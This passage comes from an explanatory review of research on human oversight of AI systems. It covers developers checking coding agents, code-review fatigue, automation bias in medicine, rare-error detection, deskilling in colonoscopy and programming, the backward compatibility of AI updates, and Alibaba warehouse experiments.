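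Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who can't check everything. That is reasonable for a demonstration that the developer will soon throw away. It is less convincing for unfamiliar code that customers will use, because developers check unfamiliar code least and are also least likely to notice its faults later. One interviewee, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

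The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and chose frequent users, so the sample leaves out people who had tried coding agents and given up. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part. Interviewees may also exaggerate how carefully they check, so their admissions of skimming are more believable than their claims of thoroughness. The finding that developers seldom watch an agent at work may not apply to tasks that run for hours.

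### Tired reviewers and lost mentoring

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code reviewers at their own employer, a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Some survey questions were about how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code. For each question in the table, the remaining respondents were neutral.

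| Compared with before AI-written code | Agreed, or said more often | Disagreed, or said less often |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

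Reviewers also reported larger code changes and more pressure to work fast. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Logs alone can't establish this, because a short review might equally mean that the code was simple.

A senior developer's review comment used to teach the code's author something they might remember next time. Now the author can paste the comment into an agent and send back the result. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs", meaning the language models that write the code. If this loss of mentoring means junior developers learn less from reviews, the company may eventually have fewer people who can review well, a delayed loss of skill like the one Bainbridge warned about. The survey can't yet show whether this is happening, because only 8 per cent of respondents had started reviewing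 after AI-written code arrived.

Developers also reported gains. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent said their reviews now focused more on larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. When they used AI to help with reviews, 78 per cent thought it improved the quality of their work and 68 per cent thought it made them faster. Descriptions of changes had improved, as the table shows. More respondents said that authors took criticism less personally than said they took it more personally.

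Even so, developers who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up. Both findings can be true, because if an AI tool cuts the time for each review by 25% but a reviewer receives 50% more changes, her total reviewing time rises by 12.5%. Reviewers could also be mistaken about working faster, and at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI-written changes took longer than others to get through review.

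Only 9 per cent of the developers whom Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable answers, and each question in the table went to between 242 and 322 people. The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small samples. If 40 per cent of the company's developers found reviewing more draining, and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it, the figure among respondents would be 57 per cent, almost exactly what the survey found. The bias could also run the other way, if the most exhausted reviewers deleted the email. Respondents also had to compare the present with a time they might not remember accurately.

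The study's findings differed depending on who was asked. The interviewees, who had heavy workloads, said that authors now ignored their comments and repeated mistakes more often. In the survey, more people said that these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Both groups could be right, since the busiest reviewers may see these problems at their worst. But a reader of the interviews alone would have concluded that the problems were getting worse across the company.

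### Team rules on AI-written changes

Some teams have responded with rules. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, collected in September 2025. "AI slop" means low-quality material produced in quantity with AI. One post described reviewers who refused any pull request of 500 lines or more. Others described teams that required authors to review their own code first, or to explain it to a colleague in a live meeting. One organisation's policy was that it is "never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI".

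A size limit doesn't reduce the total amount of code. Four changes of 500 lines take as long to read as one of 2,000, and may be harder to understand separately. The limit helps if the author has to work out how the parts fit together before splitting them, though she could ask the agent to do that. Another post described a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day, or five each. If each were close to the 500-line limit, every reviewer would need more than six hours a day to read them.

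Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found people who were already annoyed. Their study is useful as a collection of rules that teams have tried, but it can't show how common the rules are or whether they work.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most popular measure among developers was an expectation that authors check their own work before submitting it, with or without an AI tool. Of the respondents, 41 per cent had used this measure or seen it used, and 27 per cent put it among the two most helpful. For blocking very large or complex changes, the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. The lower helpfulness score is probably due at least partly to how few teams had tried it. These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether the rules reduced faults.

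Requiring authors to check their own code also moves the effort back to them. But authors who don't understand the code can't check it properly, and those in a hurry may say they checked it when they didn't. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks his team to run an AI review before submitting a change, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

Another option is to label AI-written code. Garousi (2026) recommends this in *Human Oversight and Overload*, and also recommends that a senior engineer review such code when it affects security or a program's basic structure. His column draws on his own projects with companies and on eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is closer to experienced advice than to a test. Labels could help reviewers decide where to look. One developer in the Newman study said they would check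 the logic of every condition in human-written code. Another said that knowing AI had done everything raised the question of whether the change should exist at all. Others doubted that labels were practical, because people and AI often write different parts of the same change.

Teams can also write down what their reviewers learn. About a quarter of the developers who answered questions about AI reviewing tools had added human feedback to the tools' instructions or seen others do so. A correction can then prevent the same mistake in later reviews. The airport's janitors had no way to do this for their robots. However, teams have to maintain the instructions. One developer found that agents treated some written conventions as strict rules, which the team had never intended.

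## Experiments on checking, skill and redesigned systems

In a survey, a reviewer can report that she checked less thoroughly than she wanted to, but she can't list the faults she missed. In an experiment, researchers plant the faults themselves, so they can tell which ones reviewers miss. They can also randomly assign who works with the AI system, which keeps the keenest users from all ending up in one group. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants know they are being watched and their mistakes usually harm nobody.

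### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output too readily, produces two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

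| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and only the harm is automation bias. Suppose a radiologist working alone would rate 60 per cent of the films correctly. Good advice that raises her score to 80 per cent has helped by 20 points, and bad advice that lowers it to 20 per cent has hurt by 40. Experience gave some protection against bad advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern in the diagnosis of ear infections. By its measure, invented AI advice misled medical students the most and did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

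A randomised trial with a real system gave much milder results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model, in random order. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, or 0.2 per cent of all assisted readings, a pathologist adopted the model's error and made a less accurate diagnosis.

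That 0.2 per cent is low partly because the model was rarely wrong. The rate of harmful adoption among the 120 wrong predictions was one in ten, which is a better measure of how well the pathologists guarded against errors. Even this figure probably leaves out cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway and the model's agreement made the wrong answer seem more reliable.

How the advice looks may also matter. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered case questions with and without a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent without the model to 82.6 per cent with it. The researchers then examined questions on which a physician and the model disagreed, and whether the physician thought any source the model cited supported its answer.

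| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

On these figures, supporting sources help the physicians if the model is right in more than 57 per cent of disagreements where one side is right. If it is right in 80 out of 100 such disagreements, the physicians end up with about 46 correct answers without a source and about 69 with one. If it is right in only 50, the source lowers the total from 63 to 56. A hospital would therefore need to know how often the model is right in these disagreements, which can't be worked out from its overall accuracy.

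The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those already inclined to accept the advice may have been more likely to see the source as supporting it, so the table can't show that the citation led them to accept it.

There is less evidence on time pressure, although it matters for anyone whose target has just doubled. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, lists time pressure among the things that can make clinicians accept wrong suggestions, but does not measure its effect. An experiment could settle much of the question by giving the same reviewers the same planted errors at six minutes a case and at twelve.

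### Why people miss rare errors

A better AI system makes fewer errors, which changes the reviewer's task. Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects people's performance in visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that began this research. People missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30 per cent when targets appeared in 1 per cent of the images.

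One explanation is that people stop paying attention. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, offers another. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before answering "present". Let H be the share of targets that a person finds and F the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report a target. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

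Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that when targets are common, people miss 7 per cent of them and raise false alarms in 7 per cent of cases without a target. The hit rate H is then 0.93, sensitivity d′ is 2.95 and the criterion c is zero. If hits fall to 70 per cent while sensitivity stays the same, false alarms must fall to about 0.8 per cent and c rises to 0.95, which means that people can detect targets as well as before but need more evidence before they report one.

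That can be a sensible response. Among 1,000 bags with ten weapons, a screener using the old criterion would miss about one weapon and stop 69 harmless bags. With the new one, the screener would miss three weapons and stop about eight harmless bags. A screener who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore shift. The shift is harmful only because a missed weapon is far worse than an unnecessary search.

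Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations, with no significant change in sensitivity. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

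Caruso and colleagues also found no significant difference between searches with and without time limits. Hurrying could still do harm that this comparison doesn't show. A time limit could raise misses of common and rare targets equally, and the experiments with strict limits may have used easier images.

In a hypothetical example, a team that checks an AI system's output replaces the system with one that makes a tenth as many errors per item, and uses it to produce ten times as much.

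| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Items with errors | 100 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 30 |

Both systems produce 100 errors, so the increase comes entirely from reviewers missing a larger share of them. Each item is still safer than before, because three errors per 1,000 items reach customers instead of ten. A customer buying one item should prefer the new system, even though a regulator would count three times as many accidents.

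The 30 per cent figure comes from visual search, which is a different task from reading a contract or a program. But the same kind of shift could explain part of the rise in approvals in the habituation study of code reviewers, even if the reviewers read as closely as ever. The effect may also be much worse when errors are extremely rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

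Planting known errors can make targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses when people also learned how they had done on the planted cases. But Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift towards answering "absent" when people got feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In an earlier experiment they describe, a short burst of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to answer "present" in the searches that followed.

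Planting errors takes time. To raise the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent in the example, the team would have to add about 421 items with planted errors to its 10,000. Checking the extra items at two minutes each would take about 14 hours, and someone would have to make sure that none of them reached a customer.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

These experiments show how people check a system while it is running. Bainbridge's concern about fading skill is harder to test, because researchers have to switch the system off and see what people can still do.

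In 2021 four Polish clinics gave their doctors AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. This was part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done in the three months or so before the AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months or so after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

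Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

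This comparison was observational, although it was made within a randomised trial. The trial assigned AI to particular days, but no group of doctors went without it throughout. The later patients were a little younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but couldn't adjust for every difference. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

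A heavier workload is one alternative explanation, because tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each clinic after the AI arrived. The doctors therefore seem to have done at least 74 per cent more examinations in a similar time. Clinics that stayed equally busy but had no AI would have made a useful comparison.

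In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their effort rather than losing their ability. If software reliably marks polyps, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or gives misleading results. They recommended scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it.

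Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials should follow. They also pointed out that deskilling could make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 30 per cent on days with it and 22 per cent on days without it. A trial comparing the two kinds of day would show a benefit of eight percentage points, but detection with AI would be only two points higher than before its introduction.

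A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three stages and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
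| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate had changed significantly between the first stage and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors have to search for themselves again. If that is right, the doctors most at risk are those whose AI usually works but occasionally fails, as it does in most places that rely on people as a backup.

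The results also conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate is compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish estimate is compatible with a fall as small as 11 per cent. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain this.

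### Programmers who learn with AI

Relying on AI can erode an experienced doctor's skills, and it may also keep newcomers from acquiring skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this second effect in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment run through a research programme at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions, and the others had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

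The programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it scored 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

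The programmers used the assistant in very different ways. Four had it write all their code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, almost as much as the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it about the result, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

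In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it. He objects to the finding about speed, because about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. He calculates that the other AI users were 25 per cent faster. He also points out that the assistant used GPT-4o, already an old model.

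Goedecke's more interesting argument is that faster workers do more tasks, which could make up for learning less from each. A programmer who learns 75 per cent as much from each task, roughly the ratio of the quiz scores, would need to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall. This works if each task teaches something new, but less well for debugging, because a programmer who hands every error to the AI may do twice as many tasks without practising debugging. Goedecke says he doesn't know whether the extra tasks make up for the loss.

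The software newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that the quiz didn't test writing code, which AI helps with most, and that a 35-minute tutorial hardly counts as forming a skill. Shen and Tamkin also make the second point, which is fair. The lack of a writing test matters less for oversight, because supervising a coding agent requires reading code and finding its faults more than writing it.

Coding agents may give programmers even less chance to learn, since they do more of the work without being asked. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested them and found higher productivity but poorer understanding. An employer might not notice, because the finished code looks the same. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and checked which of them qualified for supervised contests that forbid it. The results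 are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and screening out those who use it to replace practice. People chose how to use AI, so the study can't prove that their choice caused the difference, but it suggests that an occasional test without AI reveals something about skill that output doesn't.

Nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole profession. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they can do without AI, while experiments test this only in small groups. Fan proposes linking the two by randomly varying whether AI gives consenting users answers, hints or feedback, then testing them without it.

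### An update that makes the team worse

Workers also develop a skill specific to the system they use by learning where it goes wrong. For example, a delivery dispatcher who knows that her routing software sends vans over a closed bridge can send them around it. A software update can suddenly make that knowledge useless.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how updating an AI affects its work with people. Each player worked with an AI called Marvin to label objects as defective or not defective. Marvin made mistakes on certain kinds of object, and players could improve their score only by learning when to trust it. The researchers then replaced Marvin with a more accurate version. Teams did better if the new version added no new kinds of mistake, but worse if it made mistakes where the old one had been reliable.

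They measure this with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the new version is right wherever the old one was. For example, an insurer's software assesses 100 claims, 20 handwritten and 80 typed. The old version gets every typed claim right and every handwritten one wrong. The claims handler has learned this, so she checks the handwritten claims herself, correctly, and accepts the software's assessments of the typed ones. The insurer can choose between two updates.

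| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten claims right, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Typed claims right, of 80 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Software's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Compatibility with old version | – | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Team's accuracy if she keeps her habits | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Update A is the more accurate program, but the team performs worse with it. Its eight errors on typed claims go uncorrected while the handler spends her time checking handwritten claims, which the program now mostly gets right. She can learn its new faults only if she finds out about them. The insurer could at least tell her that the software has changed and which cases to distrust. The airport manager with the floor-scrubbing robots didn't know when the manufacturer had updated them.

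Bansal and colleagues also found that players learned Marvin's faults more easily when the faults followed a simple rule and occurred every time. Compatibility therefore matters most when a system fails predictably. If the old version's errors look random, the handler has not formed useful habits that an update could disrupt.

Developers can train for compatibility by penalising a new version more heavily for mistakes that the old one didn't make. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In tests on data from three high-stakes fields, Bansal and colleagues found that simply retraining on more data raised accuracy but could leave compatibility surprisingly low. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting each update to the individual user, since two people may rely on different parts of the same system. In simulations this often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compatibility,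 but the gains varied widely between users, and some versions of the method made the trade-off worse. An employer would also have to maintain many slightly different systems, which might make their faults harder for colleagues to discuss.

### Two experiments in Alibaba's warehouses

Workers do not always resent instructions from software. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers randomly divided 50 pickers at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba into two groups. A manager handed one group their lists of items to collect. The other group scanned a barcode and got their lists on a device, which suggested that an algorithm had assigned them. An algorithm had in fact set both groups' lists, and the researchers made sure the lists were equally difficult.

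Over two weeks and nearly 4,500 lists, the pickers who believed that an algorithm had assigned their work were 17.9 per cent more productive, or 15.6 per cent after adjusting for differences such as workload and time of day. They also thought the process was fairer. The gain was largest among pickers who cared most about fairness, perhaps because a manager can have favourites. A second field experiment like this one gave similar results.

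The experiment tested beliefs about who assigns work, so it doesn't show that algorithms assign it better than managers do. It also doesn't show whether the barcode encouraged one group or the manager's involvement discouraged the other. Before the experiment, pickers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table. They were paid by the hour, so the faster group earned no more for handling about 116 items for every 100 the other group handled. The manager had never chosen anyone's list, and the pickers might have felt differently if they had learned this or had worked this way for a year.

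The other experiment changed the software to suit the workers. Alibaba's packing algorithm selects a box for each order to minimise wasted space. Sun and colleagues reported in Management Science in 2022 that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that these departures slowed the work. Sometimes the packers had information that the algorithm lacked. At other times its arrangement was too awkward to carry out, and a packer who gave up on a small box had to fetch a larger one and repeat part of the job.

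The researchers trained a model to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those orders in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the original or adjusted algorithm. Among the orders the model flagged, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

Amazon planned to limit its managers' overrides, whereas Alibaba's researchers used overrides as data to improve the algorithm. Their method doesn't require knowing whether each packer had a good reason for overriding it. If some packers chose larger boxes only because they were in a hurry, the new algorithm may recommend larger boxes than necessary and use more cardboard. Packers could still override the new algorithm, and for nearly a quarter of the targeted orders they chose a larger box than it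 recommended.
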